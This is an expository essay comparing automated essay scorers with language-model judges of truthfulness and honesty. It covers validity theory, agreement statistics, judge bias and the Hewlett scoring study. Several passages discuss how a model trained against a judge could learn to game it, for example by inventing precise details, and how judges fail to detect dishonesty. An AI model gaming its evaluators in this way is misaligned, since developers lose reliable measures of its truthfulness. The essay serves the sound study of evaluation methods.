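# What automated essay scoring teaches about machine judges of truthfulness and honesty

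## How essay scorers and truthfulness judges work

An automated essay scorer is a program that predicts the score a trained human marker would give an essay. Ellis Page built the first one at the University of Connecticut in the mid-1960s, and large testing programmes have used such scorers since the end of the 1990s. A truthfulness judge, which is a newer kind of program, is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) used to assess whether a statement or an answer is true. Researchers use these judges to test, and sometimes to train, other language models.

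Automated essay scorers and machine judges of truthfulness both exist because human marking is slow and expensive. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that people taking the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012. Language models produce far more answers than that.

Specialists in educational testing call the quality that a score should measure the *construct*. For an essay it is writing skill, and for an answer it may be truthfulness. A *proxy* is a measurable feature used in place of the construct, such as the number of words in an essay. Essay scoring has some sixty years of evidence on what happens when people rely on proxies, while the evidence on truthfulness judges goes back about five. How much of the evidence from essay scoring applies to truthfulness judges depends first on how similarly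 the two work internally.

### Three generations of essay scorer

Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, coined two words to distinguish what a marker cares about from what a computer can count. A *trin* is an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A *prox* is something the computer measures to approximate a trin, such as the share of uncommon words. Later testing theory calls these constructs and proxies. Page acknowledged that his program used proxes. He wanted to simulate human ratings "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced".

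His program, Project Essay Grade, used 272 essays by high-school students, each rated independently by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer measured thirty proxes in each one, including the number of commas, prepositions and spelling errors and the average word length. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted sum of these measurements that came closest to the teachers' ratings. To score a new essay, the program took the same measurements and applied the same weights.

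The best single predictors of the teachers' ratings were the average length of an essay's words, which correlated with the ratings at 0.51, and the variation in word length, at 0.53 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The number of words in the essay correlated at 0.32, and all thirty proxes together at 0.71. Page then used weights from one half of the essays to score the other half. He printed the correlations between five judges, four teachers and the computer, and in the title he asked which one was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he thought the computer was indistinguishable from the teachers.

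Critics had told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but would fail at judging originality, so in a second experiment he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five separate traits. The same thirty counts predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69). Commas and long words don't make an essay creative, but their counts could help predict the creativity ratings because they correlated with creativity in those essays. Page also noted that his programs largely ignored word order, which is crucial to a human reader.

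People still argue about automated essay scoring while asking different questions. Williamson (2024), in *Validity of Automated Scoring*, observes that developers ask whether a program can predict human ratings, while English teachers ask whether a computer can read. A program can predict human ratings without being able to read.

The second generation replaced raw counts with features closer to what a marking guide describes. The best-documented of these systems is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE, has used since 1999. The first version drew on more than sixty features and used regression to select among them separately for each essay question. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) argued that this threatened validity, because a feature could be important for one question and absent for the next, or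 raise scores on one question and lower them on another. Their second version therefore kept ten features, used one scoring model for all the questions in an examination, and allowed people to set the weights by judgement. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten experts on writing suggest such weights. According to Attali and Burstein, weights that were not statistically optimal worked about as well as those that were.

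In the third generation, a language model receives the essay with a rubric, the written description of what each score requires, and produces a score. No one chooses the features any more, and finding out which ones the model uses has become a research problem. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied 25 models on responses to a Taiwanese test of English. They took good responses and had another model spoil one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each quality, they used the difference between the good and spoiled versions to compute a "direction" in each model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then pushed the activations along these directions while the model scored. If a model scored grammar separately, a push along the grammar direction should do much more for an essay with spoiled grammar than a push along the vocabulary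 direction, but the advantage was only about 2% of the effect.

So a rubric can list six qualities while the score depends on something close to a single overall signal. Huang and colleagues used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to the models that testing companies deploy. Some companies already limit this risk. The Duolingo English Test, for example, divides writing skill into parts and counts any language model's score only towards the part it belongs to.

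### One essay through a feature-based scorer

Attali and Burstein print a student essay that shows how the second generation works. The writer argues, in four paragraphs and about 280 words, that young people should choose their own careers. Her evidence is that successful people enjoy their work, that many Korean parents push their children towards medicine or law, and that a doctor she knew was unhappy until becoming a teacher.

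E-rater first looks for errors, using stored data on how often pairs of adjacent words and word classes occur in edited prose. It flags pairs in the essay that are much rarer than expected, and would probably flag "he/she have succeed". To score grammar, it adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm of the result. For a 280-word essay with four grammar errors, the rate before taking the logarithm is 5/280, or about 0.018. E-rater does the same for usage, mechanics and style. It adds one because many essays contain no errors of a given type, and zero has no logarithm. This makes the rates depend slightly on essay length, although Attali and Burstein took care to make the features independent of it. An essay of 280 words with no errors gets a rate of 1/280, while an error-free essay of 140 words gets 1/140, which is twice as high.

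To assess structure, a program trained on essays annotated by people labels each passage as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. The *organization* feature compares the result with a five-paragraph template that has an introduction, three main points, each with its own support, and a conclusion. The career essay has two main points and one passage of support, so it falls short by one point and two supports. A fourth main point would have earned nothing extra. The *development* feature is the average number of words in the labelled passages, so it doesn't measure whether the writer has worked out an idea, which is what a human marker means by development.

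Four features concern vocabulary. Two of them record how rare the words are and how long. For the other two, e-rater compares the essay with sample essays on the same question at each of six score levels. The weight of word *i* in the essay is

W*i* = (F*i* / MaxF) × log(N / N*i*)

where F*i* is how often the word occurs in the essay, MaxF is the count for the essay's most frequent word, N is the number of sample essays and N*i* is the number that contain the word. A word that turns up in nearly every sample therefore counts for almost nothing. One feature records which score level the essay's vocabulary most resembles, and the other how closely it resembles the vocabulary of the best essays.

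In the last step, e-rater expresses each feature as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, and takes a weighted average of the ten. Organization and development generally get the most weight, and the two features tied to the topic together get about 15%. E-rater then rescales the result to match the average and standard deviation of a human marker's scores. Across all the essays that Attali and Burstein analysed, the human scores averaged 3.67 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.31. An essay whose combined result was half a standard deviation above average would therefore get 3.67 + 0.5 × 1.31, or about 4.3.

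The score does not depend on whether the unhappy doctor existed. Critics have emphasized this, but e-rater's makers never claimed that it checked facts. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page describes suitable tasks as those "scored for writing quality rather than correctness of claims made in the response". Another ETS page states that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read". Zhang, who worked at ETS, wrote in 2013 that such systems were poorly placed to evaluate whether a claim was factually correct. Other ETS researchers wrote the same year that the systems do not explicitly evaluate "the accuracy of information" (quoted in Aull, 2024, *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*).

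### Three ways to judge truth

Truthfulness judges take on the task that ETS left to people. The earliest design is also the closest to Page's. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens to someone who cracks his knuckles a lot. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrongly answered that he might get arthritis. To mark the answers cheaply, they fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. Each example consisted of a question, an answer and the label "true" or "false". Lin and colleagues had written about 6,900 of the answers themselves as references, and some 15,500 came from language models and had been labelled by people. The resulting classifier, GPT-judge, matched human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models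 left out of its training.

GPT-judge works like Project Essay Grade, but with a neural network in place of the thirty counts. In both, people label examples, a statistical procedure fits a model to the labels, and the model labels new cases. GPT-judge doesn't look anything up. It has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training, so it uses resemblance to answers that people called true as a proxy for truth.

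The labels also determine what counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues consider an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. To account for this, they trained a second judge to rate how informative an answer is.

A second design gives the judge a reference answer. In SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and grades the tested answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge only has to check whether two short texts agree, which is much easier than knowing the truth. However, the design only works for questions that someone has already answered, and any mistake in the reference answer carries over into the judge's grades.

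Long texts have no single reference answer, so researchers have built pipelines that split a text into claims and check each one against evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how three of these pipelines developed. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. SAFE, from 2024, extends the method to other subjects. It rewrites claims to make vague references clear ("he" becomes a name) and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, because its developers thought SAFE's relevance check discarded too many good claims. The version of VeriScore that Amatya and colleagues ran compared each claim with ten web search results.

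If a text contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S/T. Precision alone would favour a text with one safe claim, so the pipelines can add a measure of recall, the smaller of 1 and S/K, where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 20, a text with 15 of its 20 claims supported gets 0.75 on all three measures. A text twice as long, with 30 of its 40 claims supported, has the same precision, but its recall is 1 and its final score is 0.86. The formula therefore rewards length, which is deliberate up to a point, since a fuller answer is often better.

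These pipelines count a claim as true if the evidence their search happens to return supports it. Amatya and colleagues found that the pipelines also credit supported claims that have nothing to do with the question, and that removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answered at length.

### Honesty and the detection of belief

All three designs judge statements, but none of them determines whether the speaker was honest, because honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they assert. A man who says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because he has heard it all his life and believes it, is honest even though his statement is false.

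True statements can mislead as well. Suppose a woman selling a car with failing brakes tells the buyer that it passed its last inspection. It did pass, but the inspection was two years ago. A truthfulness judge would mark her statement as true, and an honesty judge that checks only whether she believes what she says would also find no fault. She deceives the buyer by leaving things out, and to catch this a judge would have to consider what she wanted the buyer to conclude.

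A fourth design therefore tries to detect what a model believes, in whatever sense a model has beliefs. Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that look in a model's activations for a pattern that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Others rely on the model's behaviour. FAITH, a training method that Amatya and colleagues tested, includes a behavioural detector. It samples several answers to the same question and uses how far they agree to estimate whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether its answer reflects that knowledge.

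Agreement between samples is an uncertain proxy for belief, because a model that has learned to give a particular false answer will give it every time, whatever else it has stored. Probes have a different weakness, which Huang and colleagues discuss in connection with essay scores. Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may not affect what the model then does. Lin and colleagues thought in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "really" knows an answer, so they defined truthfulness in a way that avoided the question. An essay scorer can learn from scores given by trained markers, but no marker can tell what a model believes just by reading its text, so an honesty judge has no comparable labels to learn from.

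### What essay scoring predicts

If truthfulness judges are the same kind of machine as essay scorers, they should fail in similar ways. Three findings about essay scorers are specific enough to use as predictions about truthfulness judges.

The first is gaming, in which writers who learn what a scorer counts raise their scores without writing better. The tactics Zhang mentions are complicated words, formulaic but incoherent prose and artificial length. Webley's *Think Computers Can Replace Humans as Test Graders?* reports that Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got e-rater's highest mark for an essay that blamed high tuition fees on teaching assistants with private jets. The corresponding prediction is that answers can come to pass a truthfulness judge more often without being true more often. The pressure on the judge could be much stronger than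 any student puts on an essay scorer, because a model in training can try an enormous number of answers against the same judge.

Essay scorers also reward length and surface features. Attali and Burstein concede that a scorer that measured only length would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, though they say it would clearly not be valid. This predicts that truthfulness judges will score a longer or more polished answer above a plain one that is equally true. The effect should be weakest for judges that have a reference answer to compare against and strongest for those that see only the answer being judged.

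The last prediction concerns drift, a change in how scores relate to the construct when the writers, the texts or the scorer change. Zhang counts it as a strength of automated scoring that a program applies the same criteria every time, whereas human markers' standards shift. But fixed criteria can go out of date. GPT-judge was trained on answers from models that were current in 2021, and later models write differently. Facts change too, so an answer that was true in 2021 may not be true now, a problem with no close parallel in scoring prose style. The judge model can also become unavailable. This happened when Amatya and colleagues set out to repeat a published experiment, so they had to use a different judge.

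## What measurement theory says a score must show

Testing specialists worked out what evidence a score needs long before anyone used a language model as a judge. They call scoring *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and an interpretation of a score *valid* to the degree that evidence supports it. A program that gave every essay a 4 would be perfectly reliable, but its scores would give no information about the writing.

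The most influential account of validity comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of what people take the scores to mean, and "not a property of the test or assessment as such". An e-rater score may validly predict the mark a human would give without validly measuring how well a student argues. A judge's verdicts might likewise be good evidence about common misconceptions but poor evidence about medical advice, so calling a judge valid makes little sense without naming a use.

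### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Messick named two threats to validity and thought both affect every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the score omits part of the construct. E-rater underrepresents writing skill because it ignores whether the writer's evidence is believable. A truthfulness judge that splits a text into separate claims can have the same problem. For example, the sentence "She left the company after the fraud came to light" is false if she left a year before. But she did leave, and the fraud did come to light, so the judge will pass the sentence if the splitting loses the word "after".

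*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that a score varies with something the test isn't meant to measure. This can make the test too easy for some people or too hard for others. A student who memorises an elegant opening paragraph that fits any question gains marks for skill she may not have, while one who argues well in his second language may lose marks for spelling on a test of argument. A truthfulness judge could likewise pass a false answer because it cites an impressive source, or fail a true one because the English is clumsy. Messick described this variance as reliable, which makes it hard to notice. A judge that favours confident answers will probably favour them again the next time, so running it twice won't reveal the problem.

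How people define the construct determines which influences on a score are irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted to assess. Similarly, suppose a model says a treatment "probably" works when there is overwhelming evidence that it does. Whether a judge of truthfulness should mark the answer down depends on whether truthfulness includes expressing the right degree of confidence. The judge's developers have to decide that before anyone can say whether its score is wrong.

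### From a response to a decision

Messick's framework is broad and hard to apply. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a more practical approach. Testers write down each inference that leads from a person's response to a decision, then look for evidence for each one. There are usually four inferences. *Scoring* goes from the response to a score, *generalization* from that score to the scores the person would get on similar tasks, *extrapolation* from the test to performance outside it, and the last from the person's estimated ability to a *decision*.

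In autumn 2010, new students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology wrote two 45-minute essays, which e-rater scored. The university treated a combined score of 6 or below as a sign that a student might need tutoring. To defend this use of the scores, it had to show that e-rater scored those essays properly, that students would do about as well on other topics, that timed essays reflect the writing students do over a whole course, and that low scorers benefit from tutoring.

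In *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*, Klobucar, Deane and colleagues report correlations of only 0.29 to 0.41 between students' early writing tests, which is weak support for generalization. Correlations between the early tests and course portfolios were similar, at 0.32 to 0.43, so the support for extrapolation was not much stronger. Of the 93 students the scheme flagged as at risk, 12 ended the course with a D or an F. The researchers took this as a sign that early warning was valuable, but without a comparison group, it could equally mean that most of the flagged students had never been at risk.

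A developer who tests two language models on TruthfulQA and plans to release the one with the higher score is making four assumptions. The first is that when the judge calls an answer about cracking knuckles true, the answer is true. The second is that the results on the test's questions hold for other questions. The third is that short answers to quiz questions predict what the model will tell a worried user about joint pain halfway through a long conversation. The fourth is that the score is good enough to choose between these particular models. GPT-judge's close agreement with human verdicts is evidence only for the first assumption, which concerns scoring.

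### Why a proxy works until people act on it

Length is the best-known proxy in essay scoring. According to Klobucar and colleagues, its correlation with human scores is typically between 0.60 and 0.70. They don't find this surprising, because developing an argument takes words and short essays often lack supporting points. A correlation with length therefore doesn't prove that a scorer is invalid. They expect one from any scorer that measures good writing, provided the scorer doesn't use length as a substitute for quality.

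Essay length correlates with quality because the two have common causes. Students who have more to say and plan their time better tend to write longer and better essays. Once students learn that length counts, some will add words without adding ideas, making their essays longer for a reason unrelated to quality.

To estimate how much padding changes the correlation between length and quality, we can treat an essay's length as the sum of a part that rises with quality and a part unrelated to it. If the unrelated part has 1.4 times the variance of the other, length and quality correlate at 1/√(1 + 1.4), or about 0.65, which is in the range that Klobucar and colleagues give. If coaching leads some students to pad their essays, and this raises the ratio from 1.4 to 3, the correlation falls to 1/√(1 + 3), or 0.5. It falls further if the weakest writers pad the most. But if every student adds the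 same 100 words, a scorer that rewards length gives everyone too high a score, and an agency that monitors only the correlation would miss this because the correlation doesn't change.

Precise detail might play the same role in judging truth. A model with good information about a battle can give the exact date, so exact dates may be a fair sign of accuracy among models not trained against the judge. A model rewarded for passing the judge could learn to give exact dates whether or not it has the information. The judge's record on those other models would then be poor evidence of how well it judges this one, even though the judge hadn't changed.

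### How an accurate judge can rank two models the wrong way round

A judge can also fail when nobody is trying to influence it. Suppose models A and B each answer 400 questions. A answers 70% truthfully and B answers 75% truthfully. The judge passes 95% of A's true answers and 40% of its false ones, but 85% of B's true answers and 10% of its false ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 280 | 300 |
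| True answers the judge passes | 266 | 255 |
| False answers | 120 | 100 |
| False answers the judge passes | 48 | 10 |
| All answers the judge passes | 314 (78.5%) | 265 (66.3%) |
| Verdicts that match the truth | 338 (84.5%) | 345 (86.3%) |

The judge agrees with the truth in about 85% of cases for both models, and yet it puts A 12 points ahead when A is really 5 points behind. Agreement depends on the total number of mistakes, whereas the pass rate depends on the difference between the two kinds of mistake. If θ is the share of a model's answers that are true, *s* the share of true answers that pass and *f* the share of false answers that pass, then

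reported rate − true rate = *f*(1 − θ) − (1 − *s*)θ

This is 0.12 − 0.035 for A and 0.025 − 0.1125 for B, so the judge scores A 8.5 points too high and B 8.75 points too low.

Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate θ by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. This gives 0.385/0.55 = 70% for A and 0.5625/0.75 = 75% for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. However, the correction requires separate error rates for each model. If the developer measured them on A's answers and used them for B as well, B's corrected score would be 48%, and A's false lead would grow from 12 points to 22.

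Something similar has happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge scored it 12.7 points behind Qwen and another 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

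*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one reason why a judge's error rates differ between models. A judge tends to pass wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates models less accurate than it is, especially those from the same company. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. Model A could be a less accurate model from the judge's company, and model B a more accurate one from another company.

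A scorer's errors can distort a comparison without reversing it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then tested which follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer did very well overall, with an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.916, but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. In one comparison, expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to a second language model used as the reference. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. With only 48 answers per prompt, the spread in false alarms could partly be chance, and no human checked the reference labels. Still, this shows why a developer who wants to compare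 two things should test the judge on that comparison.

### The assumptions behind current judges

Developers often skip such tests. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed widely cited papers on language models as judges and argued that enthusiasm for such judges had outrun the evidence. They identified four assumptions: that the models can stand in for human markers, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cost-effective.

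The first matters most for validity. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but this is evidence of validity only if the human ratings measure the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, following a written definition of fluency. Of three later papers that tested judges on SummEval, one used its own definition and another gave none. Their scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. If such scores correlate with the original ratings, it is unclear what the judge and the people agreed about.

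On capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. Studies of judges' explanations for their scores checked whether the explanations sounded coherent, not whether they described how the judge reached its score. The critics also worry about scale, because developers now use related models to write training data, judge it and test the result, so an error in one can pass unnoticed through all three. On cost, they note that researchers once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as a cheap and scalable source of human ratings, but the quality of its data later declined.

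This position paper mainly discusses summarization, data annotation and safety. Its argument applies fully to a judge like GPT-judge, which was trained on labels, but less directly to a truthfulness judge with a reliable reference answer, because the standard there is a fact rather than a rater's opinion.

Agreement among judges can't replace evidence about what they are measuring. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three language models rate legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When they rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). These weak correlations don't prove that the models were wrong, because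 an average of people who barely agree is a poor standard.

Some reliability statistics describe the test material more than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check science answers against lists of ten claims. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers varied, so quoting it as the judge's reliability would have been misleading.

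### How far the comparison with essay scoring holds

The best reason to expect truthfulness judges to have essay scoring's problems is that both can learn proxies from human labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to check judges. Predictors that used only surface form, not meaning, reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels on pairs of answers, where guessing would get about half. In one set, the designers had tried to remove the advantage of length by making sure the preferred answer was never the longer one, so choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge can do well on such labels partly by learning the same shortcuts. Testing whether it responds to meaning requires experiments that change one feature of a text at a time.

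The other reason is that developers want good benchmark results as much as students want good marks. Chehbouni and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where companies could choose which of their results to disclose. Essay scoring suggests that a proxy's past success is a poor guide to how well it will work when those being scored have such a strong incentive to score well.

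But language models process meaning, which Page's thirty counts could not do. Zhu's test was designed to make surface cues weak. When an answer lacked one of the ten claims, a sentence of similar length on the same topic usually took its place. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on only 4.7% of the verdicts. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. About a third of the missing claims had no replacement sentence, which made them easier to catch, so the error rate on the harder cases may have been higher. Still, no count of commas or long words could match this accuracy, so the crudest essay-scoring failures are less likely in a good modern judge. Subtler failures remain possible, and Zhu's judge never had to decide whether a claim was true.

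Many facts can also be checked. If two judges disagree about the year a treaty was signed, someone can find the treaty, whereas there may be no further fact to settle a disagreement between trained markers about an essay. Checking the facts makes it possible to measure the error rates for models A and B and correct their scores. This advantage is smaller for questions on which experts disagree, and for long answers that would take an expert days to check.

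The comparison is weakest for honesty, because a speaker's beliefs aren't in the text. In Messick's terms, a judge that reads only the text underrepresents honesty, however good its labels are. He thought the most illuminating evidence about a score might come from studying how people produce their responses, for instance by asking them to think aloud. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a probe of its activations.

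## Studies of agreement with human markers

Developers of essay scorers and truthfulness judges first defended their programs by showing that the programs' judgments agreed with people's. Page compared his computer's scores with those of four teachers in the 1960s, and Lin and colleagues compared GPT-judge's verdicts with their own in 2021. These comparisons are easy to run, but their results depend on which statistic researchers choose and whose scores they treat as correct.

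### How to measure agreement

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of texts to which two markers give the same score. It can be high by luck when one score is very common. If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers true, choosing at random, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each marker uses each score. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If the judge and the person agreed on 90% of the answers, kappa would be 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

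Kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 6. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) instead counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the two markers' scores for the same essay. E is the average squared difference expected by chance, calculated by pairing every score from one marker with every score from the other.

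The *standardized mean difference* (SMD) compares only the averages:

SMD = (machine average − human average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is often that of the human scores, as in the example below. Suppose a machine marks each of ten essays one point too low on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Number of essays | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
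| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The machine never gives the same score as the person. Chance would produce 20% agreement, so kappa is (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or −0.25. The correlation is 1, because the machine puts the essays in the same order as the person, with the same gaps between them. For QWK, D is 1. Each set of scores has a variance of 1.2 and the averages differ by 1, so E is 1.2 + 1.2 + 1² = 3.4, and QWK is 1 − 1/3.4, or 0.71. The SMD is −1/1.095, or −0.91, and it is the only one of these statistics that shows the machine scores too low. If students need a 4 to pass, seven pass with the human scores and three with the machine's.

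The SMD has its own limitation, since it can miss disagreements about individual essays. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives those marks in reverse order. The averages match, so the SMD is 0, but the correlation is −1.

QWK also depends on how much the essays' scores vary. If the human scores in the table had a variance of 3 instead of 1.2, the same one-point error would give a QWK of 0.86. A scorer can therefore get a higher QWK on one set of essays than on another without being more accurate.

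### Nine engines against human markers

The best-known comparison of essay scorers came out in April 2012. Mark Shermis, a dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, tested nine scoring engines from developers that included ETS, Pearson and Carnegie Mellon University. The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the work. Six American states supplied about 22,000 student essays in eight sets, which people had already scored. The developers trained their engines on 60% of the essays, and the published results came from a test set of 4,343.

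Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human scores. Education Week (2012) reported that the two sets of scores "by and large" matched, and a University of Akron press release described "virtually identical levels of accuracy". The table gives the results from Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), which he first presented in 2013. The engine columns show the median of the nine engines.

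| Essay set | Target for the engines | Kappa, two people | Kappa, engines | QWK, two people | QWK, engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two scores | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First marker's score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First marker's score | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two scores | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two scores | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
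| 5 | Higher of two scores | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of two scores | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Sum of two scores | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum, with some third readings | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

People did better than the median engine on seven of the nine rows by kappa, but on only four by QWK. Perelman thought scale length might explain part of the difference, since earlier research had found that QWK tends to rise and kappa to fall as a scale gets more points.

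He also objected to the data. Markers had scored sets 3 to 6 for understanding of a text, not for writing. One question was about the obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and the markers had a list of acceptable points. The answers in five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words. Shermis and Hamner had also removed the paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge how an essay was organised.

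His main statistical objection was that Shermis and Hamner compared each human marker with the other, but compared the engines with a final score derived from both. In sets 3 to 6, the final score was the higher of the two. Suppose an answer is on the border between 3 and 4, and each marker is equally likely to give either score. The two markers agree half the time. The higher score is 4 in three cases out of four, so an engine that always rounds up matches the final score 75% of the time without judging the answer any better than they do.

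Set 2 avoided this problem because the target was one marker's score, which the other marker did not influence. For ideas and style, the second marker's QWK was 0.80, and the engines' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Perelman also pointed out that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five statistics gave 405 results, some of which would look good by chance, and that Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests.

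At least one later analysis of the Hewlett data came from two ETS employees, and ETS had entered an engine. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on plans to use machine scoring in Australia's national school tests, Perelman cites their work, *Validity and Automated Scoring* (Bennett and Zhang, 2016), as refuting any claim that the engines matched human reliability in those data.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, in 2013 that the criticisms mostly did not make sense. "We're at least doing some research," he said, while his critics were doing little. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said he had agreed to this condition so that he could test the vendors' software. He said others could analyse the results further and that some of the data were already online. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about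 the unequal targets.

### The case for the machines

Defenders of automated scoring have a better argument than the one Shermis gave. It starts with the flaws of human markers, who get tired and have opinions. On set 8, the two markers gave the same score only 29% of the time. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes a marker who overlooks a missing required part because they like something in the answer that the rules do not ask for, or because they share the writer's beliefs.

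Human markers also reward length. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman estimates that length accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. He blames short tests for the strong link between length and score, and I think the evidence supports him. But an engine that rewards length on such tests may be copying its human markers accurately.

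The 2012 figures also support the engines when the comparison with human markers is fair. If two equally good markers correlate at *r*, a third equally good marker should correlate with the sum of their scores at *r* × √(2/(1 + *r*)). This is higher than *r* because adding two scores cancels some of the error in each. On sets 1, 7 and 8, where the target was the sum of two human scores, the human markers correlated with each other at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61, so a third should have reached about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68. The median engine reached 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, so it ranked these essays about as well as another trained marker would have. The low kappas on sets 1 and 7 also understate how well the engines did, because a sum has about twice as many possible values as a single score and is harder to match exactly.

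### From essay scores to true and false

Besides GPT-judge's 90 to 96% agreement on models left out of its training, Lin and colleagues reported two harder tests. A version trained only on answers from GPT models agreed with human verdicts 90% of the time on UnifiedQA, a model family with a different design and very different-looking answers. On answers written by a person, it agreed 89.5% of the time.

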